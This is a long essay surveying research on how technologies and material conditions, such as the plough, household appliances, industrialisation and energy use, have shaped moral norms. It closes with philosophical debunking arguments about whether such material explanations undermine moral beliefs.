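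The plough study is open to this worry because many of the countries whose ancestors did not plough are in sub-Saharan Africa. Alesina and colleagues found similar results when they left that region out. In *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, Vu (2025) found that the relationship survived another correction for similarity between neighbours. He also found that ancestral ploughing does not predict how many men are in the labour force, which counts against the idea that ploughing merely marks countries where fewer people work. According to *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Baiardi and Naghi reanalysed the data with machine learning in 2024 and found a larger effect on women's participation. The relationship has held up fairly well, but researchers are less sure of its size and cause.

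### What the children of immigrants carry with them

Even if the plough did reduce women's work centuries ago, laws and industries might explain why the difference has lasted. A country with many mines and few offices offers women fewer jobs, whatever its people believe. Alesina and colleagues therefore studied the children of immigrants. These children live under the same laws and look for work in the same markets as their neighbours, but they learned some of their beliefs from parents born elsewhere.

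Daughters of immigrants to the United States were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force if their parents came from a country with a ploughing past. This difference is 35% to 50% of the gap between countries, and Alesina and colleagues take that share as a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from norms that families pass on. A husband's background may matter too. Wives were about 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to work if their husband's parents came from a ploughing country, though some of these men had probably married women with the same background.

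In European surveys, children of immigrants with a ploughing background were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely than other immigrants' children to agree that men have more right to scarce jobs. This is the best evidence that a belief, and not only a habit, outlived the farming that may have produced it. But the relationship is only about half as strong without adjusting for income in the parents' country. Immigrants also differ from people who stay behind, and may settle near one another and recreate the institutions they left.

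Folklore provides another measure of the norm. Vu used a catalogue of the world's oral traditions that records how often stories portray men as more violent and active than women, and women as more dependent and domestic. These portrayals are more common in countries that historically used the plough. Among countries with equally biased stories, the relationship between ploughing and women's work is much weaker. This is what one would expect if the plough affected women's work by shaping norms, though some of the stories may be older than the plough.

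### Machines in the home

Running a house in 1890 was heavy physical work. Only 24% of American houses had running water, and the average household carried about 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) argues that electricity and household machines freed married women to take paid jobs. In the figures it uses, the average household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 in 1975.

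They also describe a trial from 1945–46, in which researchers timed farm wives doing laundry with and without electrical equipment. One of them, Mrs Verett, took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load by hand and 4.5 hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing 1.75 hours. She also walked a little over 600 feet instead of more than a mile.

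In their model, each household decides when to buy the machines, which become cheaper over time, and whether the wife takes a job. In the main version, married women's participation in the labour force rises by 51 percentage points over the century. Cheaper appliances alone would have raised it by 28 points, and the rise in women's pay relative to men's alone would have raised it by 10. The remaining 13 points come from the combination, because a woman can respond to better pay more easily if housework takes less of her day. In another version, appliances account for slightly more than half of the observed rise.

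Greenwood and colleagues build much of this result into the model by assuming that women do all the housework and that the machines cut the hours it takes. Because the model has no norm against wives working, it can show that more women could have taken jobs without such a norm changing, but it can't show whether the norm changed. The researchers accept that changing norms may have mattered too.

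Families may also have bought machines because the wife was already earning. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* describes the view that new norms and new kinds of jobs, not appliances, brought women into paid work. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* tries to separate cause from effect using American census data from 1960 and 1970. It predicts whether a married woman owned an appliance from how common the appliance was among single women in her state. Single women did not become more likely to work in that decade, so their purchases are unlikely to reflect a general rise in women's employment. *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez, 2025) reports that labour force participation in Peru rose as imported appliances became cheaper, though many other things changed there between 1981 and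 2017.

### Cleaner shirts

By contrast, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that the same machines gave housewives much less free time than people might have expected. Some inventions mainly replaced work that husbands, children or servants had done, such as chopping wood and carrying water. Others brought work back into the house, as when families that had sent their washing to a laundry bought a machine and the wife did the washing herself.

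Standards also rose. People who had once worn a shirt for several days began to expect a clean one every morning, and advertisers told mothers that a grey collar or a germ on the kitchen floor was their fault. Higher standards could easily use up the time that machines saved. Electrical equipment cut the time Mrs Verett took to wash and iron a load from 8.5 hours to about 2.4, but if her family had started changing their clothes three and a half times as often, she would have worked as long as before.

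Here the change in norms constrained women rather than freeing them. When washing a shirt took half a day of hard work, a woman could send her son to school in a dirty one and nobody thought much of it. Once she had a washing machine, she no longer had that excuse. Cowan's evidence for the new standards comes mostly from advertisements, magazines and household manuals, which show what women were told to do more clearly than what they believed.

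Time diaries support her claim about hours. The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Vanek's figures include shopping and child care, which partly explains why they differ so much from those Greenwood and colleagues use. In 2009 the economist Valerie Ramey combined many old surveys and estimated that housework by women of working age fell by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and then by another 12 over the next forty years.

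These figures are a serious problem for the claim that women took jobs because machines had freed their time. By 1965 electric washers and refrigerators were common and about a third of married women were in the labour force, but women's housework had fallen by less than an hour a day. Much of the later fall may have happened because women had jobs and let some of the housework go. The figures are consistent with the weaker claim that machines made it easier to combine a job with housework. Before the machines, a wife who took a job had to hire help or leave her family in dirty clothes. Afterwards she could keep up an ordinary standard by working in the evenings, if she ignored the higher standards that advertisements promoted. Cowan accepted that the machines made this possible, but denied that they caused women to take jobs.

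### Sons of working mothers

If machines made it easier for some wives to work, the example of those wives may have changed what the next generation thought of wives working. In *Mothers and Sons* (2004), the economists Raquel Fernández, Alessandra Fogli and Claudia Olivetti found that American men whose mothers had worked were more likely to have wives who worked. Such men might also differ in class, region or religion, so the economists looked for something that had led some mothers to work but had little to do with their families' views.

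During the Second World War, more women took jobs in states that sent a larger share of their men to fight. A generation later, married women in those states were more likely to work if they were the right age to have husbands who had been boys during the war. The war's effect on mothers thus seems to have carried over to their sons' wives. This suggests how a small rise in women's employment could grow, since each generation of working mothers would raise more men willing to marry a woman with a job.

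These men may have learned to approve of working wives, but Fernández, Fogli and Olivetti point out that a man whose mother worked might also be more helpful around the house, which would make it easier for his wife to take a job. Their main results can't separate the two explanations because they measure whether wives worked, not what husbands believed. The finding about immigrants' sons is weak evidence that beliefs played a part, because a ploughing ancestry is more likely to affect a man's opinions than his skill at housework.

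### When workers want to ban child labour

Machines also brought women and children into factories. In the early nineteenth century, women and children added little to the output of farms in the northeastern United States, so factories could hire them cheaply. The economic historians Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff found that factories there employed many of them. In Britain, early spinning machines created jobs that a child could do, such as tying broken threads. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week. School became compulsory in England in 1880.

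The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti explained such laws in 2005 by asking when adult workers would want them. Children compete with unskilled adults for jobs, so a ban raises adult wages, but parents lose what their own children earn. Suppose a father earns 10 and would earn 12 under a ban, while each working child brings home 1. If three of his children work, he opposes the ban because he would gain 2 and lose 3, but if only one works, he supports it because he would lose only 1.

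Parents decide how many children to have long before anyone asks them about a ban on child labour, and they have more if children can earn. Where child labour is legal, many families are large, depend on their children's wages and want it to stay legal. Where it is banned, families are smaller and want to keep the ban. Two countries with the same machines can therefore keep opposite laws.

In Doepke and Zilibotti's account, a change in technology can break this pattern. When skilled work begins to pay much better, some parents have fewer children and send them to school. These parents have no child's wage to lose, so once there are enough of them, a majority supports a ban. The account fits Britain fairly well, since wage inequality rose before the main reforms, and families became smaller and schooling spread at around the same time as the later reforms. It fits the 1833 reform less well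 because most workers could not vote, although they could strike and petition.

The account also doesn't explain why people who had no wages to protect took up the cause. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land steward who opposed slavery in the colonies, published a letter comparing the children in Bradford's mills to slaves. In the United States, the National Child Labor Committee, founded in 1904, sent the photographer Lewis Hine to take pictures of children in mines and mills. These campaigners drew on moral ideas that already had supporters, and they wanted to protect other people's children.

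The sociologist Viviana Zelizer argued in *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985) that Americans came to value children differently between the 1870s and the 1930s. Courts at first compensated parents for a child's death according to the wages they had lost, but later awarded large sums for children who would never have earned their parents anything. This is better evidence that values changed than a ban on child labour, which a worker might support only to raise his own pay. But parents could more easily treat their children as priceless once they no longer needed the children's wages, so Zelizer's evidence does not rule out an economic cause.

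Child labour laws may have done little at first. The economic historian Carolyn Moehling compared American states that set a minimum age for factory work between 1880 and 1910 with states that did not, and found that the laws explained little of the decline in child labour. Many parents had evidently stopped sending their children to work for other reasons, possibly including better wages and new beliefs. Opposition to such laws was strong among farmers, who employed their own children, and the federal law of 1938 exempted most farm work. This is roughly what Doepke and Zilibotti's account predicts.

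In later work, they warned that moral campaigns can backfire. If foreign consumers boycott goods that children make, the children may move from export factories to family farms, where they no longer compete with adult workers. The adults then have less reason to support a ban on child labour.

### Why some norms last longer

Any explanation of these cases has to allow for beliefs changing at very different speeds. The plough appears to have left differences in belief that lasted for centuries, whereas American opinion on working wives reversed in less than forty years.

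Alesina and colleagues see norms as rules of thumb that save people from working out what is best each time. A rule can last simply because nobody has a strong reason to check it. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn argued in 2021 that people keep such rules longer if their ancestors lived in a stable climate, since what had worked for the grandparents would usually work for the grandchildren. Vu applied this idea to the plough. When he added the stability of the ancestors' climate to the original analysis of immigrants' children, the estimates became much less precise. In a survey of more countries, he found that the plough's effect was weaker among people whose ancestors had lived through an unstable climate.

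Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found that Giuliano and Nunn's code did not match the analysis they described, and that a published correction had fixed only some of the errors. With the code corrected, the relationship between climate and tradition was less clear-cut.

The contrast in speed also comes partly from what researchers measured. The plough studies compare groups with one another, and a gap between groups can last while all of them change. Alesina and colleagues found a similar gap in data from the 1950s and 1960s, before most of the recent change in rich countries. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46%. That 21-point rise is much larger than the 12-point gap between countries that Alesina and colleagues attribute to thousands of years of ploughing.

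## Theories that tie a whole society's values to its energy and wealth

The plough, the pill and the washing machine each seem to have affected beliefs about a few kinds of conduct. Some scholars argue that when a society changes how it gets its energy, or grows much richer, its beliefs about authority, wealth, sex and violence tend to change together. If they are right, a technology as important as the steam engine can change moral views that seem unrelated to it.

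### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), distinguishes three systems of values over the last 20,000 years. Foragers live on wild plants and animals, farmers live on domesticated ones, and fossil-fuel societies also use coal, oil and gas. A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and any further energy can go to heating, building, transport and other uses. The table combines his energy figures, as given by Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* and by IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), with the attitudes he finds in each kind of society.

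| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day (kcal) | 4,000–8,000 | Up to about 30,000 | About 230,000 (the West, 1970s) |
| Political hierarchy | Resist it | See it as natural | Oppose it, at least in theory |
| Inequality of wealth | Disapprove | Approve | Accept some |
| Typical Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Male dominance | Accept a mild form | Insist on it | Reject it |
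| Violence | Accept it in some disputes | Leave it mainly to rulers | Strongly disapprove |

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The three figures may not be comparable, because the first two appear to measure wealth, while 0.25–0.35 looks like a range for income after tax. Household wealth in rich countries today usually has a Gini above 0.6, so by that measure fossil-fuel societies are more unequal than farming societies were.

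*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) describes tolerance of violence as falling at each stage, and tolerance of hierarchy as rising with farming and falling again with fossil fuels. Morris thinks at least 10% of foragers died violently, compared with perhaps 5% of farmers and under 1% of people today.

Morris's explanation starts from what each way of life makes possible. Foragers can't fence off plants scattered over a huge area or store a large kill, so a hunter does well to share meat today in the hope of getting some tomorrow. Farmers' children need to inherit fields, wells and herds, and he argues that men therefore became anxious to know which children were theirs. Farming states also needed roads, ports and canals. Neither families nor wages could supply enough labour to build them, so rulers forced people to work. Later, factories paid wages that attracted free workers, and the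 skills the factories needed had little to do with physical strength.

In Morris's account, more energy supports a larger and denser population, which needs new forms of organisation. People try out different values to go with them, and societies whose values suit their economy outgrow their neighbours, conquer them or attract imitators. Values can spread this way even if nobody adopts them for economic reasons.

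Such competition can be decisive even when it is slow. Suppose hierarchical and egalitarian farmers start equal in number, but the hierarchical population grows 0.1 percentage points faster each year. It will be 2.7 times as large as the other after a thousand years and about 150 times as large after five thousand. After two centuries, roughly the time since the Industrial Revolution, it will be only 1.2 times as large. Differences in population growth therefore act far too slowly to explain how quickly people in industrial countries turned against slavery and male rule. Most of them must have changed their minds, copied others or learned different values as children.

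In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (2022), Morris accepts that people in modern societies adopt new values largely because they can see what they lose by keeping the old ones. He also allows that fossil fuels may have changed values by giving people time to reflect on right and wrong, which he regards as the same theory with a different mechanism. But the two mechanisms lead to different predictions. If values spread because they help societies compete, people should come to approve of dictatorship if dictatorships start to do better, whereas values that spread because people had time to think might survive a change in which kinds of society succeed.

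The evidence is best for farming. People in the Middle East, China, Mexico and Peru took it up independently, and all of these regions ended up with powerful rulers, steep hierarchies and forced labour. The Industrial Revolution happened only once and spread from Britain, so historians can't easily tell whether fossil fuels favour equality or something else about the first countries to use them did. Farming societies also varied, as the plough studies show for women's work.

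Few farmers left any record of their beliefs. Perhaps one Athenian in ten could read a little, and Morris acknowledges that most surviving texts come from a small, male elite. A peasant who bowed to his lord may have thought the lord deserved it, or may only have feared a beating.

The energy figures are rough too. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, says his estimates were close to those of the geoscientist Earl Cook, who published his in 1971 without giving any sources. The rise from 30,000 to 230,000 is too large to be a mistake, but hierarchy may depend less on how much energy people have than on whether a few of them can control its source. For example, some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves. They caught huge numbers of salmon, dried them for the winter, and fished at places a family could own.

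Slavery is a harder test for Morris's theory. He calls forced labour "functionally necessary" to farming societies and thinks all or nearly all of them had slavery or serfdom. But both had largely gone from England by about 1600, when most people there still lived off the land. Vermont's constitution banned adult slavery in 1777, and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, before either had much industry. Morris can reply that Atlantic trade was already raising Britain's energy use by 1600. However, slavery in the Americas grew with the same trade, and later with Lancashire's steam-powered mills, so for two centuries rising energy use accompanied more slavery in some places and less in others.

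*Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017) describes a broader objection from the classicist Richard Seaford. Seaford argued that Morris assumes competition and efficiency drive all cultural change, and so makes the ideology of modern capitalism look like a law of nature. His criticism is fair about the mechanism, since Morris told 80,000 Hours that the correlations are strong but that nobody has yet shown what produced them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected instead to what Morris's theory implies about whether values can be justified.

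### Safety, education and the wish for freedom

In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that people go on valuing whatever was scarce when they were young. People who grew up with hunger or war will care a great deal about order and a steady income, while those who grew up safe will take these for granted and care more about self-expression, including having a say in decisions and living as they choose. Prosperity should therefore change a society's values slowly, as younger generations replace older ones.

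Inglehart asked people to pick their country's two most important goals from a list of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two "materialists" and those who chose the last two "postmaterialists". In western Europe in the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one, but among the youngest adults the two groups were roughly equal in size.

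Inglehart tested whether young people are more idealistic and grow out of it by comparing people born in the same years across surveys spanning three decades. These groups did not become steadily more materialist as they aged, which supports his emphasis on upbringing. But people of all ages gave more materialist answers when inflation was high. A woman who values free speech as much as ever may still want the government to deal with prices first, so some of the shift in these answers is verdict change.

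Inglehart helped start the World Values Survey in 1981. Every few years, its researchers interview a new sample of people in each country. The questions include how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and which qualities children should learn at home. The political scientist Christian Welzel combined twelve of the questions into an index of "emancipative values". These twelve cover children's independence, choice over sex and reproduction, women's equality, and people's say in public life.

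Welzel puts less weight on how safe people felt as children and more on what they can do. A free press, for example, is of little use to someone who can't read. As people gain money, education and contacts outside their village, they have more use for freedoms, so they come to value them and then demand them from the state. Of the general theories, this is the closest to the claim that moral views follow the options people have.

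Countries' average scores rise with income and education. Correlations of around 0.7 are common, so income or education alone accounts for about half of the variation between countries. Within a country the link is much weaker. Graduates are usually more permissive than people in the same country who left school early, but a Swede with little schooling typically gives more emancipative answers than a graduate in Pakistan. So the society a person lives in seems to matter more than their own income or education.

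It is also unclear whether wealth or values changed first. In 2018 Damian Ruck, Alexander Bentley and Daniel Lawson used the answers of people born in different decades to estimate national values through the twentieth century. Tolerance and secular attitudes tended to rise before income did, the opposite of the order expected if wealth changes values. Their method assumes that older people's answers still reflect the values of their youth, but Inglehart's theory makes much the same assumption. The last step in Welzel's account, that values lead to political rights, is also in doubt. In 2017 Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen found no robust evidence that such values lead to democracy, and some evidence that living in a democracy strengthens them.

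The economist Robin Hanson thinks rich countries are returning to foragers' attitudes. In his view, people still have foragers' inclinations, which farming societies had to suppress. In a 2010 post quoted in *Liberals versus conservatives*, he argues that wealth lets people return to ways that feel more natural, except in schools and workplaces, where industry needs ranking and discipline. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he adds that competition between cultures is now too weak to stop this return. The theory fits the relaxation of sexual rules fairly well, but it doesn't fit rich societies' lower tolerance for violence than foragers had. It is also hard to refute, because Hanson can attribute any habit that foragers lacked to the needs of industry.

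### Countries that grew richer and moved apart

If wealth changes every society in the same way, values should become more alike as poor countries catch up with rich ones. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in 2024 using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. They measured how far apart the countries' average answers were on each of 40 questions. The spread grew on 27 questions, especially those about tolerance and obedience. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

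Countries with similar incomes still had similar values throughout the period. Richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but Jackson and Medvedev found no clear link between wealth and distinctive values in Asia or Africa. Countries' values also became more like their neighbours' over time.

Their comparison of Canada and Hong Kong is less of a problem for Inglehart than it first appears. Income per person was about $25,000 in both places in 2000 and roughly doubled by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap widened from 0.20 to 0.30, but acceptance rose by about half in both places.

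Two countries' values can even move apart for decades before they converge. Suppose the share of people who accept divorce in year t is 1/(1 + e^(−(t − m)/10)), where m is the year the share reaches one half. In one country m is 2000, and in the other it is 2030.

| Year | First country | Second country | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 12% | 1% | 11 |
| 2015 | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| 2050 | 99% | 88% | 11 |

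The observed divergence has slowed since the 2000s, as it would near the middle of such a process. But a late start can't explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more. It also doesn't easily explain why average answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed over forty years on the questions where countries diverged most.

Norms about everyday behaviour may be moving in a more uniform direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about what is appropriate in ordinary situations. Norms had generally loosened, although large differences between societies remained. People can also move apart within a single rich country. Americans became more polarised on political issues between 1988 and 2024, mainly because groups of like-minded voters moved further from one another between 2008 and 2020.

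Rich illiberal states are another problem for the simplest version of these theories. Singapore is wealthy and well educated, but the same party has governed it since 1959. Welzel reported in 2021 that the cultural region a country belongs to accounts for about 70% of the variation in democracy between countries, and that this share has barely changed in 120 years. He attributes this pattern to regional differences in emancipative values. But if those differences persist after incomes have caught up, something besides wealth must be maintaining them.

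In the Gulf monarchies, some people have become more religious as they have grown richer. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2008 that oil wealth tends to keep women out of paid work, and so preserves norms that other kinds of growth weaken. If he is right, a society's norms depend on how people get their money as well as how much they have.

### Values when machines do the work

Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), argues that scholars should study the future of human values systematically. Hopster replies that people might come to hold a vast range of values, and that forecasters should keep to the realistic ones. Theories that tie values to energy and wealth offer a way to narrow the range, for example for a society in which machines do most of the work and output per person is several times what it is today.

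Morris expects people to give up many of their present values, perhaps fairly soon, as those values stop being useful. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows whether democracies or authoritarian states will make better use of AI, and that other countries may copy whichever succeeds. In his account, equality spread partly because industrial economies gained from ordinary people's talents. If machines supply the talent instead, equality has less of an economic advantage, so his theory weakly suggests that hierarchy would increase.

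Inglehart's prediction would depend on whether people felt safe. If everyone could count on a good income, his theory predicts that the children who grew up with it would care more about self-expression than their parents did. If many people lost their jobs and feared for the future, it predicts that their children would care more about order. Either change would take about twenty years to show up among adults.

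Inglehart and Welzel would probably disagree about whether support for freedom would grow in a society where everyone receives a generous allowance but few people have skills that others need. Inglehart's theory predicts that it would, because people would be secure. Welzel's gives less reason to expect it, because people would have money but might have less education and less bargaining power against whoever paid the allowance.

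Hanson's theory suggests that people living comfortably off machines would become more like foragers. But in *Forage vs Farm Future* he considers a future in which software copies of human minds do the work. He thinks these copies would earn very little, and that their poverty could help bring back farmers' norms, which people enforced through fear.

All of these predictions go well beyond the data. In most countries in the World Values Survey, people became richer while they also got more schooling and employers needed more skilled workers. The surveys therefore can't show which of these changes affected values, or how values would change if incomes rose while the need for workers fell.

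The small oil states come closest to such a society, because most citizens of Qatar and Kuwait live well while foreigners do most of the work. These states suggest that wealth and safety may not be enough to make people value freedom, but there are only a few, and they share a region and a religion. Norway also grew rich on oil, and its people are among the most permissive in the world, but they were already educated and democratic when the oil money arrived.

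## Whether a material explanation discredits a moral belief

Someone who thinks slavery is wrong may be unsettled to learn that they would probably have thought otherwise if they had lived on good cotton land in 1850. If their options explain the belief, they may wonder whether they have any reason to trust it. This worry is the basis of a *debunking argument*, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth.

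Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. He hasn't learned that the belief is false (one species does in fact grow wild there), but he has lost his reason for holding it. An argument of the same kind about options runs as follows:

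1. People hold a certain moral belief because their options made it cheap to hold.
2. What makes a belief cheap has nothing to do with whether it is true.
3. A belief is unjustified if its cause has nothing to do with its truth and nothing else supports it.
4. Nothing else supports this belief, so it is unjustified.

If the argument works, it can count against old beliefs as well as new ones. The planter's approval of slavery had causes too, so the argument gives nobody a reason to approve of slavery again.

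### Street's dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known argument of this form, with natural selection as the cause. Nearly everyone thinks they have a reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return a favour. Creatures inclined to think the opposite would have left few descendants. The argument is against realism, the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street argues that realists have two ways to relate these truths to natural selection, and that both fail.

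Realists can say that selection's influence on our values had no relation to the truth about value. Selection then pushed people's values about as wind and tides push a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda. The boat could get there only by luck, so most judgements about value are probably wrong. Or realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth about value. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Believing that one should return favours helped people because it made them return favours, and would have helped them whether or not the belief was true.

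Careful thought can't solve the problem, in her view, because people can test their value judgements only against other value judgements. If all of these judgements came from a source unconnected with truth, the ones used for testing would be no more reliable than the ones being tested.

Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* (2011) defends realism by considering two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection has led people to many true judgements, because it made them enjoy and approve of much the same things. If not, most of their judgements about value are wrong, and realists should accept that. Artiga's *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) argues instead that the main objections to a link between selection and moral truth are flawed. Others object that Street's argument proves too much. According to a Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt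 and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common response is that the argument would also make reasons for belief depend on people's attitudes, which many philosophers find crazy. Street thinks the argument does extend to reasons for belief.

Street says that any cause of people's values could raise a similar dilemma if it meets two conditions. The cause must have affected so many of their values that calling it a distortion would lead to general scepticism. There must also be a better explanation of its influence than that it helped people see the truth.

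Changes in options rarely meet the first condition. The cotton gin may have distorted southerners' views of slavery, but it had little to do with their belief that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children. A southerner who suspected a distortion could have checked his view of slavery against beliefs like these. Dale and Saad call an argument against one set of values a local debunking argument, and one against all values in some domain a global one. They think global arguments are probably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what one believes. An engineer who accepted a global argument would have no obvious reason to build an AI system that followed her own values.

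### Testing the premises

It is often doubtful that people came to hold a moral belief because it required little sacrifice. White southerners may have voted differently without changing their beliefs, and Brown traces British abolitionism to a political quarrel. In *The Evolution of Value Systems*, Bisin (2017) also finds the causal claim in Morris's much broader theory unconvincing. Morris's statistical test compares countries by how much of their output comes from outside farming and how secular their values are, but a correlation between the two can't show which came first.

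The options people have may also explain why a belief spread without explaining why each person held it. Suppose a hundred people hear the same good argument against a practice. Ten accept it at once, and sixty more accept it after a substitute for the practice appears. The substitute explains the increase, but all seventy may hold the belief because of the argument.

What makes a belief easier to hold is sometimes also relevant to whether it is true. Tiled roofs made the villagers' night fires much less dangerous, which caused their new belief and was also a good reason for it. A cause is more plausibly irrelevant to a belief's truth when it changes people's gains but not the harm to others, as when a higher price for cotton made slavery look better to slaveholders.

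Bisin's discussion of selection counts against the view that values are good because they spread by helping societies succeed. In the models economists use, a population can settle on any of several norms, which need not be the best available. The adoption of farming may be an example. Farming destroyed the habitat of wild plants and animals, so each family that took it up left less for those who still foraged, and everyone could end up farming even if all of them would have been better off as foragers. Ranalli makes a related point about people at the bottom of a society. A society like ancient Rome may last for centuries, but a slave there would have had good reason to prefer a less successful one.

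The third premise allows for other support. The man who took the pill can look up baobabs in a book, but philosophers disagree about what the moral equivalent would be. Four replies to the debunking argument give different answers.

### One principle, new circumstances

People may have kept the same principle, such as "do no grave harm unless you must". New options change which harms are necessary, so the principle leads them to a different verdict. This fits both the village and the woman who gives up meat when a good substitute arrives. Her new verdict rests on a concern for animals that she already had.

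However, almost any change will fit the principle if "must" is read loosely enough. If Europeans "had to" have slaves to sweeten their tea, the principle forbids very little. Many defenders of slavery also did not appeal to necessity. Aristotle and Calhoun, for example, said that slavery was good for the slaves. And the people who decided that slavery was necessary were usually those who profited from it, so self-interest could distort their judgment even if everyone accepted the principle.

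### Losing a motive to be wrong

People who profit from a practice have a motive to think well of it. When they stop profiting, they lose that motive, so their later view may be more reliable than their earlier one.

Suppose someone could examine many practices, some wrong and some permissible, and record how often three kinds of people condemn them. The strength of a condemnation is how many times more likely people are to condemn a practice if it is wrong than if it is permissible. The strength of an approval is how many times more likely they are to approve of a practice if it is permissible than if it is wrong. A strength of 1 means the opinion is no evidence.

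| Who is judging | Condemn it if wrong | Condemn it if permissible | Strength of condemnation | Strength of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who profit from the practice | 20% | 2% | 10 | 1.2 |
| People with nothing at stake | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| People who profit from condemning it | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 10 |

Someone who starts out 50% confident that a practice is wrong should become about 91% confident after hearing one of its beneficiaries condemn it. Hearing a beneficiary approve of it should make them only 55% confident that it is permissible.

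So this reply favours views whose holders gain nothing from them, and most of all views whose holders lose something, rather than later views as such. Slaveholders who began to praise slavery while cotton was making them rich belong in the top row, and their praise was almost worthless as evidence. A Manchester family that opposed slavery and paid more for sugar as a result deserves more trust than a mill owner who also opposed it but whose own treatment of workers looked better by comparison. The debunking argument is thus much stronger against the antebellum defence of slavery than against abolitionism.

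The same reasoning counts against a new belief when technology makes a harmful act easier or cheaper. In the twentieth century, intensive farming made meat cheaper while confining far more animals indoors. Hundreds of millions of people gained from thinking this acceptable, so their acceptance is weak evidence that it was. Condemnation from someone who eats meat is stronger evidence that it was wrong. When technology makes an act easier or cheaper for people and they soon come to approve of it, their earlier doubts deserve more weight than their new approval if the act harms someone else.

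Contraception is harder to judge this way. Young people gained from a more relaxed view of premarital sex, but parents and parishes had gained from the stricter one, so neither side's confidence is much evidence that it was right. The better argument for the relaxed view is that contraception had made sex less likely to produce a child nobody could support. This applies an old principle, that people shouldn't risk having such children, to new facts.

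Someone who no longer has a motive to hold a mistaken moral belief may still not see that it is mistaken. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* gives the example of John Newton, a deeply religious man who traded in slaves without moral scruples. He left the sea in 1754 but did not publicly attack the slave trade until 1788, after others had organised against it.

A more serious problem is that enslaved people had the most to gain from condemning slavery. Olaudah Equiano would fall in the bottom row of the table, which would make his condemnation nearly worthless as evidence. That is absurd, because he knew what slavery was like and he stood to gain freedom from the harm in dispute. Any fair test of reliability has to count what people know as well as what they stand to gain.

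### Evidence from trying the alternative

Elizabeth Anderson's pragmatism, with its "experiments in living", more easily accommodates that kind of knowledge. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she applies it to the question of what people owe one another. If she is right, a new option can improve people's beliefs by letting them see what happens without the old practice. The option's role in causing those beliefs would then be no reason to doubt them, just as a telescope's role in causing beliefs about Jupiter's moons is no reason to doubt those.

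Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that social power biases moral belief and that argument alone does little to correct the bias. For example, most slaveholders were unmoved when abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, holds that experiments correct such biases better when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. After emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people fought over the terms of their work, and in doing so changed what others understood by free labour.

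An experiment still needs a standard of success, and people can disagree about that for the same selfish reasons as before. Planters judged emancipation by sugar output, while abolitionists judged it by what happened to families. Anderson's requirement that everyone have a say would deal with this dispute, but it is also a moral principle, and a planter who thought the freed people inferior would have rejected it. Living under a new practice may also change how people judge it. If they approve of it after twenty years, they may have discovered its merits or may only have got used to it.

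### Values people can endorse

In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply published in Morris's book, Korsgaard (2015) distinguishes the values people happen to hold from those they would be right to hold. Morris explains only the former. People who hold a value also take it to be more than useful. A peasant who bows to his lord out of respect thinks the lord deserves it, and he might stop respecting him if he came to believe that deference merely helps farming societies compete.

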